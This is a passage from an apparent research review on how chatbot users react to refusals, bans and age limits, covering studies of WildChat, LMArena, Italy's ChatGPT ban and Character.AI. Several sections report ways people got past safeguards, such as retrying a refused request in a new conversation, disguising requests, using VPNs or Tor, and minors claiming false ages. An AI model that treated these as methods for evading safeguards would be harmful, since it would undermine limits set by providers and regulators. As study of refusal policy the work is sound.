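The effect may also depend on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points in the general sample and by 2.9 in the risky one, although the model version and the website were the same. The two intervals overlap, so some of the difference may be chance. Another possible explanation is that people who often make risky requests expect refusals and are less discouraged by them.

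GPT-3.5 Turbo is the clearest case of users continuing after a refusal. After its refusals, 41% of the follow-up messages were empty, and 78% of the rest repeated the request or escalated. Escalation alone made up 17.3% of the non-empty messages after a refusal, compared with 4.6% after an answer. The estimate of +8.2 points would have been statistically significant if each conversation had come from a different person. But many came from the same people, and allowing for this made the standard error more than six times as large. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to +1.9. Because some users made the refused request again and again, a provider that saw more users continue after a refusal might wrongly conclude that refusals did not harm its business.

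Refusals also differ from answers in length and speed. Short refusals by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo led to a loss of 16.6 points, and long ones to a loss of 9.6. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that slower replies make chatbot users less likely to send another message. Since a short refusal usually arrives sooner than a full answer, its speed may keep some users in the conversation and offset part of the loss. RAW measures the combined effect of the refusal, its wording and its timing. This helps a company decide whether its model should refuse, but is less useful for deciding how to word a refusal.

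All of these models are much older than the ones people use now, and the two sites were unusual. According to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), people could use WildChat's chatbot for free, without an account, if they agreed to share their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users were more technically skilled than most and notes that a large share were heavy users. People who wanted to make forbidden requests anonymously may also have preferred the site. Kireyev warns against applying the percentages to consumer products and recommends that companies run the method on their own logs.

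### Where users go when a conversation ends

RAW records the same outcome whether a user gives up an activity, opens another company's chatbot, or starts a new conversation with the same chatbot.

Users often return to a request in a new conversation. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, collected 275,635 requests for stories from WildChat and linked those with similar wording, including across conversations. For 94.2% of the requests linked to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation. Among sensitive requests, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer.

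Among people who retried both ways, repeating the request in a new conversation got past the refusal 28% of the time, compared with 7% in the same conversation. A user who has learned this will leave the conversation right after a refusal, and RAW will count that as disengagement.

The matched pairs may contain many such users. In the three largest groups of risky WildChat conversations, 77% to 84% of the pairs came from a single internet address. In one pair, the same address sent the same question about a Second World War game twice within a month. The user ended the conversation after the refusal but continued it after the answer. If the refusal came first, this person hadn't given up, yet the pair counts as evidence that refusals drive users away.

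Kireyev also paired conversations from different addresses, and the estimated losses for the two GPT-4 Turbo versions grew from 11.9 to 27.6 points and from 3.8 to 10.1, although the requests in these pairs were less alike. Repeat visits by the same person therefore probably don't explain the whole effect. But pairing different people doesn't show whether the refused user also started a new conversation.

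Suppose that 100 users get a refusal, and 13 who would have stayed after an answer leave. Five of the 13 repeat the request in a new conversation, six take it to another product and two drop it. The refusal has stopped two people from asking, but RAW's estimate is −13 points, the same as if all 13 had dropped the request. A user who accepts the refusal and asks for a pancake recipe counts as continuing, despite having given up the original request.

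### One refusal and a known policy

In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) distinguish the effect of a single message from the effect of a policy, the set of rules that governs a chatbot's replies throughout a conversation. RAW estimates the effect of a single message. Behavioral training changes the policy, and users can learn about the change from repeated refusals or from other people.

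Chance refusals happen only where another try might succeed. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time and each try is independent, a user who tries four times has an 87% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>). If it refuses 99% of the time, the chance is only 4%. Once users know a refusal is reliable, they have less reason to repeat the request and more reason to disguise it, go elsewhere or give up. RAW could therefore overestimate how many people would keep repeating a request after a change in training, and it cannot predict which of the other options they would choose.

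RAW also cannot measure refusals that are nearly certain, because there are too few answered conversations for comparison. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky requests, and the estimated chance of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of them. Kireyev estimated a loss of 24.5 points for this model, but the interval, from 12.9 to 36.1, was too wide to include the estimate in the main results. When Kireyev left out the requests with the most predictable outcomes, the loss fell to 18 points. Similarly, in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score the pseudo-scientific statement in all 15 runs on the paper's website. Athey and colleagues suggest rerunning the model, but this would only confirm that the refusal is consistent, without providing answers for comparison, so they also exclude such cases.

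The method is least useful for the requests that providers would most like to study. If training raises the refusal rate for fake reviews from 50% to 99%, it leaves almost no chance variation from which to infer how users respond. The remaining evidence comes from borderline requests, such as those involving copyright, and the people who make them may differ from people seeking help with serious crimes.

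### Following users after a chance refusal

Records that link a person's conversations would show whether someone who left came back with the same request. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their IP address, which is unreliable because one person may use several networks. Deshmukh and colleagues had to merge addresses that sent nearly identical requests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes better records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identify users by their logins and cookies.

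Longer histories could also reveal delayed effects that a study would miss if it stopped at the next message. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that users settled early into a way of writing to the chatbot and changed it little afterward. If people also learn early which requests are worth making, a chance refusal in someone's first week could still affect their requests months later.

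A provider could look for effects of refusals on what users ask later by comparing users whose first borderline request happened to be refused with users whose first such request happened to be answered. Later requests are less suitable because the first response may have influenced whether the user made them. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, all of whom had the same chance of a refusal. Over the next month, the refused group makes 2,400 attempts of that kind at the provider, including disguised ones, and the other group makes 3,000. The refusals have then reduced attempts at the provider by 600.

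To find out where those attempts went, researchers would need records from other products, perhaps from volunteers who let them track their browsing. If the refused group made 1,450 attempts at other AI products and the answered group made 1,000, then 450 of the 600 missing attempts moved to those products, a displacement rate of 75%, and the other 150 stopped. This estimate would still cover only the effect of one refusal, not of a policy that users know about, and people who want help with something forbidden may be the least willing to let researchers track them.

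## Experiments on refusals and warnings

RAW depends on refusals that a model happens to produce. In an experiment, researchers decide which response each person sees. They can therefore also study requests that a model would almost always refuse, and compare different wordings of a refusal. Most of these experiments have measured what people think of refusals. The studies that followed people for weeks afterward tested persuasion or a retrained model, not refusals.

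### How people rate different refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States. Each person put eight requests to a mock chatbot and rated the replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The requests sounded neutral, but the researchers gave each one a good or bad motive. For example, someone who asked for classic jokes had to imagine either collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for material that could offend certain groups.

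GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

- A direct refusal declines and gives no reason.
- An explained refusal adds the reason.
- A redirection declines and offers related information.
- Partial compliance gives vague, general information and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
- Full compliance answers the request.

Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their motive. Direct refusals caused the largest drops in ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance caused drops less than half as large. The researchers separately tested nine language models, which seldom partially complied.

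These ratings are weak evidence of what a refused user does next. The participants didn't need the jokes, so they had no reason to look for them elsewhere, and the researchers couldn't check whether people stayed in their roles. Willingness to use a chatbot again also reflects opinions of the whole product, not just of how it handles the kind of request it refused.

Partial compliance could also raise or lower the number of requests in a provider's log. A seller who asks for fake reviews and gets general remarks about good reviews may think the model misunderstood and ask again, or may settle for the remarks. Each participant saw only one reply to each request, so the study can't show which reaction is more common.

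### Votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, people make their own requests. Two models answer each request, and the user votes for one answer or declares a tie. The site picks the models at random, so people with risky requests are no more likely than others to get a strict model.

If one model refuses to write an insulting limerick and the other writes it, the voter compares two responses to the same request. A preference for the limerick therefore can't be due to the stricter model receiving riskier requests or more impatient users, a problem that RAW tries to solve by matching. But the site randomly assigns models rather than refusals, and a model that refuses often may also write better or worse than its rivals.

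Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons. A classifier separated refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as a model's statement that it has no access to current prices. The remaining votes in each row were ties:

| Response | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% |

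Against an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time. After adjusting for the models involved, the length of each response and how closely it matched the request, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21. Voters therefore seem to object to something in ethical refusals besides the missing answer.

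They were slightly more forgiving when the request was clearly risky. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request and 7% if it didn't. Longer ethical refusals also did better, although nobody randomized their length, and models may write longer refusals to some kinds of requests than to others.

A vote differs from a later attempt because the voter already has the other model's answer. Someone who votes against a refusal to write a fake review may already have a finished one, and so have no need to rephrase the request or go elsewhere. Pasch also excluded conversations with more than one user message, about 13% of the data, partly because they could include attempts to get around a refusal. Excluding them makes the votes easier to interpret but removes the later attempts from the data.

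### A model of risky requests and market shares

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes and a discrete choice model to estimate how refusals affect whether people make safe or risky requests and which language models they choose. A discrete choice model gives each option a value and predicts that more people will choose the options with higher values.

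In the simplest kind of discrete choice model, the share of people who choose option *j* is

*share of j = e<sup>u<sub>j</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>u<sub>k</sub></sup>*

where *u<sub>j</sub>* is the option's value and the sum runs over all options. As an invented example, let an answer to a risky request be worth 2 from a proprietary model and 1 from a weaker open-source model. A refusal is worth 0, and so is making a safe request instead. If the proprietary model refuses 80% of risky requests, using it for one is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. The formula then gives these shares:

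| Refusal rates | Proprietary | Open-source | Safe request instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 10% | 63.6% | 25.9% | 10.5% |
| Proprietary 80%, open-source 10% | 30.1% | 49.7% | 20.2% |
| Both 80% | 40.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% |

In the second row, the open-source model receives most of the risky requests despite its weaker answers. Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates show the same pattern. Proprietary models give better responses but refuse more, which lets open-source models compete for risky requests. They predict that requiring the same moderation for every model could concentrate the market in favor of proprietary ones. In the example, such a rule moves the market from the second row to the third and raises the proprietary model's share of all risky requests from 38% to 55%. More people also switch to a safe request, because they can no longer avoid the refusals by using the open-source model.

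The example also gives a displacement rate of 71%. When only the proprietary model becomes stricter, it loses 33.5 points, and the open-source model gains 23.8 of them. This rate comes from the formula, not from users' behavior. The formula always divides the people who leave one option among the others in proportion to their existing shares, here 25.9 to 10.5. Shapiro makes the same market-share assumption, which is doubtful for refused users. A more flexible model can allow people's tastes to differ, but it needs data on where different people go.

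LMArena votes contain little information of that kind. Users write a request before they know which models will answer, so their votes don't show them taking a refused request to a competitor they chose. Kireyev and Vitorino therefore have to derive market shares from votes, which also don't reflect people's habits or the prices they would pay. Their prediction about concentration is plausible because it mainly requires that people with risky requests dislike refusals. Any estimate of how many of those people would switch, and how many would make a safe request instead, depends much more on the assumptions.

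### How users adapt to a changed model

Experiments can also show how a different model changes what people write. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned some people to DALL-E 2 and others to the more capable DALL-E 3, without telling them which they had. A third group used DALL-E 3 with software that rewrote their descriptions. Everyone made at least ten tries.

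People with DALL-E 3 wrote descriptions that were 24% longer than those of the DALL-E 2 group, and their images came closer to the target. When the researchers later ran the DALL-E 2 group's descriptions through DALL-E 3, they got only 51% of the improvement. The rest came from people adapting their descriptions to the better model, which they did by trial and error in less than half an hour.

Users seem to adapt similarly outside experiments. In chatbot logs, Zhu and colleagues found that 246 users changed their phrasing when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But those users chose when to switch, and may have done so because they had new tasks in mind. Random assignment rules out that explanation for the DALL-E result.

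Developers often test a new model by replaying old requests, which misses any adaptation. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, divides the effect of a new model into two parts:

*total effect = effect on the old requests + effect of the change in requests*

Suppose users worded all their requests for fake reviews openly, and the old model fulfilled 90% of them. The new model fulfills 10% of open requests and 70% of disguised ones. Replaying the old requests on the new model gives a fall of 80 percentage points. But if users learn to disguise half of their requests, the new model fulfills 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%. The total effect is a fall of 50 points, because the change in requests undoes 30 of the 80.

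Users can also learn not to ask for what a model does badly or refuses to do. Li points out that an experiment may miss an improvement if people have stopped requesting what the old model did badly, and the same could happen with refusals. If a provider gave a more permissive model to sellers who learned last year that the old one wouldn't write fake reviews, many of them might never find out about the change. A short experiment would then underestimate how much refusals had reduced their requests.

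The DALL-E experiment can't show whether people give up, because the researchers chose the task and paid people to complete it. Measuring that requires following people who have goals of their own.

### Following people after a conversation

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested whether a chatbot's discouragement changes what people do later. They worked with seven Reddit communities to contact people who had just posted a toxic comment that moderators removed. About 12%, or 893 people, agreed to take part. After they agreed, the researchers randomly assigned them either to talk with a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation. Both groups had agreed to talk, so a difference between them couldn't come from one group being more willing to discuss its behavior.

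The chatbots used stories, community rules or questions about the person's own conduct. Many conversations seemed to go well. In the second half of the study, the researchers introduced less confrontational chatbots. With these chatbots, 34% of conversations contained some self-reflection and 11% contained hostility. Some participants said they would try to be less toxic.

The researchers then compared behavior in the four weeks after the removed comment. Participants who had reflected on their behavior showed no statistically significant difference from the control group in the toxicity of their comments, in further removals or in how much they posted.

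A provider that counted promises in its logs would have judged these conversations successful. The participants may have wanted to make a good impression, or they may have meant what they said but failed to act on it. Those who reflected may also have rarely posted toxic comments before, which would make any improvement hard to detect. The experiment doesn't rule out a small effect. It also tested only persuasion, which left participants free to post as before, whereas a refused user loses the model's help.

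A company can also test a change in a model's training by randomly assigning users to the old or new version. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did this with Ash, a mental health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained the new version to prefer replies that, according to a model of past users' behavior, would lead people to respond constructively and come back. For three weeks, about 6,700 users received the new version and a similar number kept the old one.

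The share of users who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, but total time in conversation didn't change significantly. Users expressed a positive emotion in 11.9% of the exchanges that the researchers classified, compared with 10.0% in the control group, and described a new insight in 10.2%, compared with 9.2%. The frequency of complaints and signs of distress didn't change significantly.

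The Ash trial shows that a provider can assign newly trained behavior to individual users and detect changes in what they write over several weeks. But it didn't test refusals, and it covered only one product. A user who never came back may have felt better or moved to another chatbot.

### A trial that separates stopping from moving

A provider could combine the strengths of these studies to test whether refusals reduce fake reviews. It would randomly assign some users to a model that refuses requests for fake reviews and leave the others with the old model. It should randomize by user instead of by message, so that each seller meets the same policy throughout. Sellers who work together should be in the same group, or the control group will hear about the refusals.

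Few users make any particular restricted request. If one user in 500 asks for fake reviews, a trial as large as Ash's would include only about 13 of them in each group. The provider should instead select people who asked in the months before the trial and then randomize them. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

*n ≈ 16 · σ² / δ²*

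where σ is the standard deviation of attempts per person and δ is the difference to detect. If σ is 4 attempts a month and the provider wants to detect a fall of 0.6, it needs 16 × 16 / 0.36, or about 711 people per group. At one requester in 500 users, finding both groups would take a pool of about 711,000.

Participants would have to agree, before assignment, to share records of their use of other AI products. Analysts would also have to keep counting people who leave. If half of the sellers whose requests are refused leave and the other half ask as often as before, attempts per remaining user stay the same, even though the provider receives half as many attempts in total.

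The results might look like this, in attempts per person per month:

| | Old model | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|
| Open attempts at the provider | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Disguised attempts at the provider | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Attempts at other AI products | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Total | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Open attempts have fallen by two thirds, but total attempts have fallen by only 12%. Of the drop of 2.0 in open attempts, 0.6 continued in disguise, 0.9 moved elsewhere and 0.5 stopped. The displacement rate is the share of the 1.4 that moved or stopped which moved, 0.9 / 1.4, or 64%. A satisfaction survey would help measure the burden on users, but it couldn't replace any row of the table.

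The trial should last for months, since people need time to learn what the model refuses and what other products offer. Experimenters often discard the first weeks to remove short-lived reactions. Li notes that this gives more weight to the later period, when the two groups make different requests. Discarding the first weeks suits a study of lasting behavior, but not a comparison of how two models handle the same requests.

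Analysts also need to treat each person as one observation. Ash's users averaged more than eight sessions each, and treating those sessions as independent would have made the margin of error look nearly three times too small.

### Limits on what a control group may receive

The control group in such a trial would keep receiving fake reviews. Sellers can consent to that, but the shoppers whom the reviews mislead can't. For requests about weapons or abuse, no provider could justify helping a control group to measure the effect of refusing.

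A provider could avoid this problem by refusing everyone and varying only the wording. It could randomly give some users a bare refusal and others an explanation or a safe alternative, in the styles that Zheng and colleagues compared, and then count later attempts. Suppose 20 of every 100 users take the request elsewhere after a bare refusal, and 12 do after an explanation. The explanation has then prevented eight moves per 100 users. But the trial measures only the effect of the wording. Because nobody received help, it can't show how many of the other 12 would have used another product even if they had been helped.

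A provider can also study requests that do little harm when fulfilled. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals concerned requests that the moderation tool hadn't flagged, such as cheating in video games. A control group could receive help with these. But people who want to cheat in a game may give up more easily than people planning a fraud, so the displacement rate may not apply to fraud.

If a provider can't give a new model to everyone at once, it can randomly choose the order in which users get it. The users still waiting serve as the control group, and nobody receives harmful help for longer than the rollout requires. But a rollout may last only a few weeks, which leaves users little time to adapt.

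Another design keeps the refusals the same for everyone and randomizes who sees a notice about them, similar to the warnings search engines show on some searches. Half of the users would be told, before typing anything, that the model doesn't write fake reviews. Comparing how often the two groups later ask for fake reviews would show whether knowing the policy deters people, including those who would never have triggered a refusal.

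All of these trials need a rule for stopping early. The Ash team kept its usual safety checks running and would have ended the experiment if distress or complaints had risen.

Using simulated users would avoid exposing real people to the experiment, but simulated users may not predict how real ones behave. The Ash team compared simulated and real results for 43 pairs of chatbot strategies. The two sets of results agreed on the better strategy in 65% of pairs, which is not clearly above chance. Agreement rose to 86% among the 14 pairs where both results were statistically significant. Even an accurate simulation of conversations with one product would omit what people do on other products, so it couldn't be used to estimate a displacement rate.

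## Sudden restrictions at AI products

A provider that can't run a trial can still learn something from a sudden restriction. If a regulator blocks a chatbot overnight, its users didn't choose to lose it, and the date is known. Researchers can therefore compare what people did just before and just after, and look for signs of where they went. Several AI products have been suddenly restricted since 2023. Most of these restrictions removed much more than a trained refusal does, and none of the studies of them measured a displacement rate.

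### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series extends the earlier trend past the date of a restriction and measures how far the actual figures differ from it. Suppose a product receives 100, 98, 96 and 94 attempts at role-play in four successive weeks, then restricts role-play and receives 72, 74 and 76 in the next three.

| Weeks since the restriction | Attempts | Old trend, continued | Difference |
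|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 92 | −20 |
| 1 | 74 | 90 | −16 |
| 2 | 76 | 88 | −12 |

The restriction removed 20 attempts at first, and the gap then closed by 4 a week. Comparing the average before (97) with the average after (74) would have given a fall of 23 and hidden the recovery. As an equation, with *t* for weeks since the restriction and *D* equal to 0 before it and 1 from then on:

*attempts = a + b · t + θ · D + ψ · D · t*

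Here *a* is 92, the old trend *b* is −2, the immediate change *θ* is −20 and the change in trend *ψ* is +4.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed demand in the same weeks. It also needs the right date. If the company announces the restriction two weeks early and users rush to finish their stories, attempts will rise just before the cutoff and the extended trend will be too high. Even if these conditions hold, the result covers only one product, so it can't show whether users stopped making the 20 missing attempts or made them elsewhere.

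### Synthetic control

Synthetic control estimates the missing counterfactual from other places. Difference-in-differences often relies on one comparison group as it stands, whereas a synthetic control is a weighted mix of several, chosen so that the mix follows the affected place closely before the restriction. In this invented example, the figures are an index of searches for some piece of software:

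| | Two weeks before | One week before | Week of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Austria | 26 | 33 | 35 |
| 60% France + 40% Austria | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| Italy | 20 | 24 | 46 |

The mix of the two neighbors matches Italy exactly in both earlier weeks, although neither resembles it alone. Without a ban, Italy's index would presumably have reached 26. It reached 46, so the ban's estimated effect is +20.

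Two weeks are far too few in practice, because some mix will fit a short record by luck. The method also assumes that the mix would have kept matching Italy without the ban, that no other event affected only Italy that week, and that the ban didn't affect France or Austria. The last assumption is reasonable for countries but would be a poor one for rival chatbots, which could be contaminated controls.

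### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns. Italians regained access late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for signs that people got around the block. The easiest way to do this was with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

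The researchers collected daily data on Google searches about VPNs across the European Union. They used a generalized form of synthetic control, which predicts Italy's figures from patterns shared by the other countries instead of from a fixed mix of those countries. On the first working day of the ban, searches were 52.2 percentage points higher than predicted. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points over the working week. These are points on Google's relative index, not percentages of all Italian searches, and they can't be converted into a number of people.

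Since someone may search for a VPN without installing one, Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined the use of Tor, free software that hides where a connection comes from. Tor has publicly listed entry points and unlisted ones called bridges, which are harder for a firewall to recognize. The number of Italian bridge users rose by roughly 10% (about 9.4 log points), while the number using the listed entry points barely changed. This is consistent with people trying to reach a service that had blocked them. But neither VPN searches nor Tor use measures visits to ChatGPT, and nobody can work out what share of its Italian users kept using it without knowing how many there were before the ban.

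Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied the work of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the first two business days of the ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization were about half as likely as expected to release a new version of their software. After that, the difference disappeared. Kreitmeir and Raschky infer that the developers spent two days finding a way around the ban and then worked as before.

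The result behind this inference is weak. A developer released something on only 2.4% of days, total activity didn't fall, and developers without a listed organization showed no effect. The same researchers later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 developers and adds Spain to the comparison. In this version, less experienced Italian developers were about 10% *more* likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and experienced ones showed no general change, only small declines in routine tasks. The paper calls the evidence on VPNs "tentative". If output never fell, there was no recovery to show that people got around the ban, so the search and Tor figures are better evidence that they did.

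*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period, from February to May 2023, and estimated that Italy's ChatGPT ban lowered productivity by 6.4%. Productivity returned to about its earlier level after ChatGPT became available again, as we would expect if the ban caused the fall.

Circumvention makes such an estimate too small, because some of the people whom the researchers count as cut off still have access. If *c* is the share of affected users who get around the ban and lose nothing, then

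*measured effect = (1 − c) × effect on people who really lost access*

A measured fall of 6.4% implies a fall of 8% among those who lost access if *c* is 20%, and 12.8% if *c* is 50%. Bonabi and colleagues acknowledge this dilution but don't measure *c*. As a check, they repeated the analysis for the first week alone, when they expected little VPN use, and got similar results. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so the first week may be as diluted as any other.

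Many people kept using ChatGPT by circumventing the restriction, so an analyst who overlooked this might conclude that losing access hardly mattered. Similarly, an analyst might underestimate how much a refusal affects the users it stops if other users have learned to evade it.

Sources disagree on whether Italians could have moved to another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky write in their second paper that Claude and Google's Bard remained available. Bonabi and colleagues give later European release dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, which would have left developers with few general alternatives. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, was available to paying users. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects using only programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using only other languages. If some developers switched to Copilot, a smaller drop in the supported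 languages would be expected, but the difference is within the margin of error.

Italy's ban cut off access to the whole product, so people had more reason to get around it than they would a trained refusal. They could also do so with a VPN, because the same model was still answering people in other countries, whereas a VPN doesn't help with a refusal that the model gives everywhere. The Italian evidence therefore shows that people quickly look for a workaround when they lose a whole product, but researchers can't use it to estimate the displacement rate for a refusal, especially now that people have so many other products to choose from.

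### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, many of them created by other users. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on October 29, 2025, the company announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. It first limited them to two hours a day. This too differs from a refusal, because it shut out minors whatever they wanted to talk about, while adults could go on as before.

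According to Jones's *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, the web traffic company Similarweb estimated that the website received about 184 million visits a month just before the limit took effect. Similarweb also estimated that 52% of the site's American visitors were 18 to 24, but it doesn't report under-18s separately, so even an accurate later total wouldn't show how many minors had left.

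User counts are no more helpful. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports a figure of 20 million monthly users, which the chief executive gave before the limit. In October 2026, a group of state attorneys general still cited more than 20 million in a court notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). It's unclear how old the attorneys general's figure was. Even if it was current, new adult users could have replaced minors who left.

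The restriction also has no single start date for an interrupted time series. The two-hour limit began in October and the cutoff in late November, and Jones reports that some heavy users kept an hour of chat a day for several weeks longer. The platform kept changing afterward. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users' anger over advertisements, tighter limits on free use, new filters, age verification and the replacement of models they liked. In October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy and announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it might have to close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. Comparing traffic in late 2025 with traffic a year later would therefore measure the combined effect of the restriction and these later events.

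Some minors probably kept using Character.AI by lying about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the site, describes its age limits as weakly enforced and easy to pass with a false age. A 15-year-old who gets around the restriction by claiming to be 19 looks like an adult in the company's records. Other minors may have stayed for different features, and their visits would still add to the site's traffic. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, hoped that teenagers would take up the company's AI games, videos and stories, but acknowledged that some might go to other chatbots instead.

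### Small sites that recruited Character.AI's users

Some users went elsewhere. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) includes interviews with four developers of small companion and role-play sites. After the age limit, teenagers filled Reddit threads with pleas for alternatives, and developers advertised to them there.

Minh Luong, who built the site OpenCharacter, said users arrived "almost immediately" from Character.AI's online communities. Luong got the first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few people to promote the site on TikTok, and said the total later reached 100,000. Dennis Colley launched HereHaven in January 2026 and said its core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. "People are leaving Character.AI," Colley told the Bureau. "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." A third site, Seewa AI, had nearly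 400 users.

The developers could see where they had found their users, and Colley and Luong describe the same route from Character.AI, so at least some users very likely moved. It is harder to tell how many. The developers reported the totals themselves, and these don't separate people who left because of the age limit from adults who disliked the filters. OpenCharacter collected no ages. One teenager may also have opened accounts at several sites while keeping the old one under a false birth date.

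The larger gap in the evidence is the number of people who stopped using chatbots. Suppose that 50,000 of OpenCharacter's accounts belonged to teenagers whom the age limit had driven out. If 100,000 teenagers left Character.AI, at least half of them moved to another site. If 2 million left, OpenCharacter received 2.5% of them. What the developers reported fits both cases, because developers can count only the people who arrive at their sites, and reporters who interview them won't meet the people who gave up on chatbots.

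Total traffic at rival sites wouldn't show whether displaced teenagers had moved there. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism cites an analysis of 110 companion sites that puts visits from the United Kingdom at between 46 and 91 million a month. Several million extra visits from these teenagers could go unnoticed in a range that wide.

### What teenagers and parents report

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines what teenagers chose to post online about relying on companion chatbots, but it doesn't follow those who lost access. Some teenagers accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing comfort and creative play along with it, and they asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. An age limit can therefore displace people whom a refusal of sexual role-play would never have affected, because it also ends conversations that the narrower restriction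 would have allowed.

*What Parents Can See* (2026) compares Reddit posts by teenagers and parents. Among 996 posts in which teenagers named a platform, 62% named Character.AI. Parents mentioned companion platforms about half as often as teenagers did, which suggests that a survey of parents would miss many of the teenagers' moves between platforms. Asking teenagers would be better, but those who entered a false age might not admit it.

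Records of app use could show, without relying on anyone's memory, which apps people opened more often after their Character.AI use suddenly fell in November 2025. Apptopia, an app-data company, has used such records to compare how much time people spent on Netflix before and after they downloaded Character.AI. Brown and colleagues used comparable records for visitors to adult websites. Researchers would still have to identify the minors in the sample and account for use in a web browser.

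### Thirty disruptions at companion products

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked beyond single cases. They collected 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which one of 19 platforms changed or ended people's relationships with an AI companion, and sorted them into six types:

| What changed | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A service, character or model disappeared | 11 | The shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app |
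| Users could interact less, or lost older conversations | 7 | Character.AI's limits for under-18s |
| Users could say, request or receive less | 5 | ChatGPT sending sensitive conversations to other models |
| A new model took over behind the same companion | 4 | Character.AI's change to a model called PipSqueak 2 |
| One way of reaching the companion disappeared | 2 | The removal of SpicyChat from Apple's App Store |
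| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika's removal of erotic role-play |

The restrictions in the third row are the closest to a trained refusal. In these five cases, people could still open the product and talk to the companion, but a policy or a change to the model narrowed what they could do. Character.AI, for example, introduced a separate experience for teenagers that restricted romantic and mature conversations, and later ended their open-ended chats. Besides behavioral training, the category includes filters and systems that pass a conversation to a different model.

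A restriction leaves users more choices than a shutdown does. When Soulmate closed, its users had to go elsewhere or stop. Someone whose companion refuses a romantic scene can also rephrase the request, or stay and talk about something else. Companies gave adequate warning of five of the 11 disappearances but none of the five narrower restrictions, which makes the restrictions harder to date.

Do and colleagues then measured distress around the 19 events that had a clear date and enough discussion. They gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Classifiers labeled each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list provided two measures of grief. They used an interrupted time series to estimate the change on the day of each event. To account for changes in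 mood across Reddit, they also included three communities that the events didn't affect, which were about movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

On average, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is less certain than the other two because its interval includes zero. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before an event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%.

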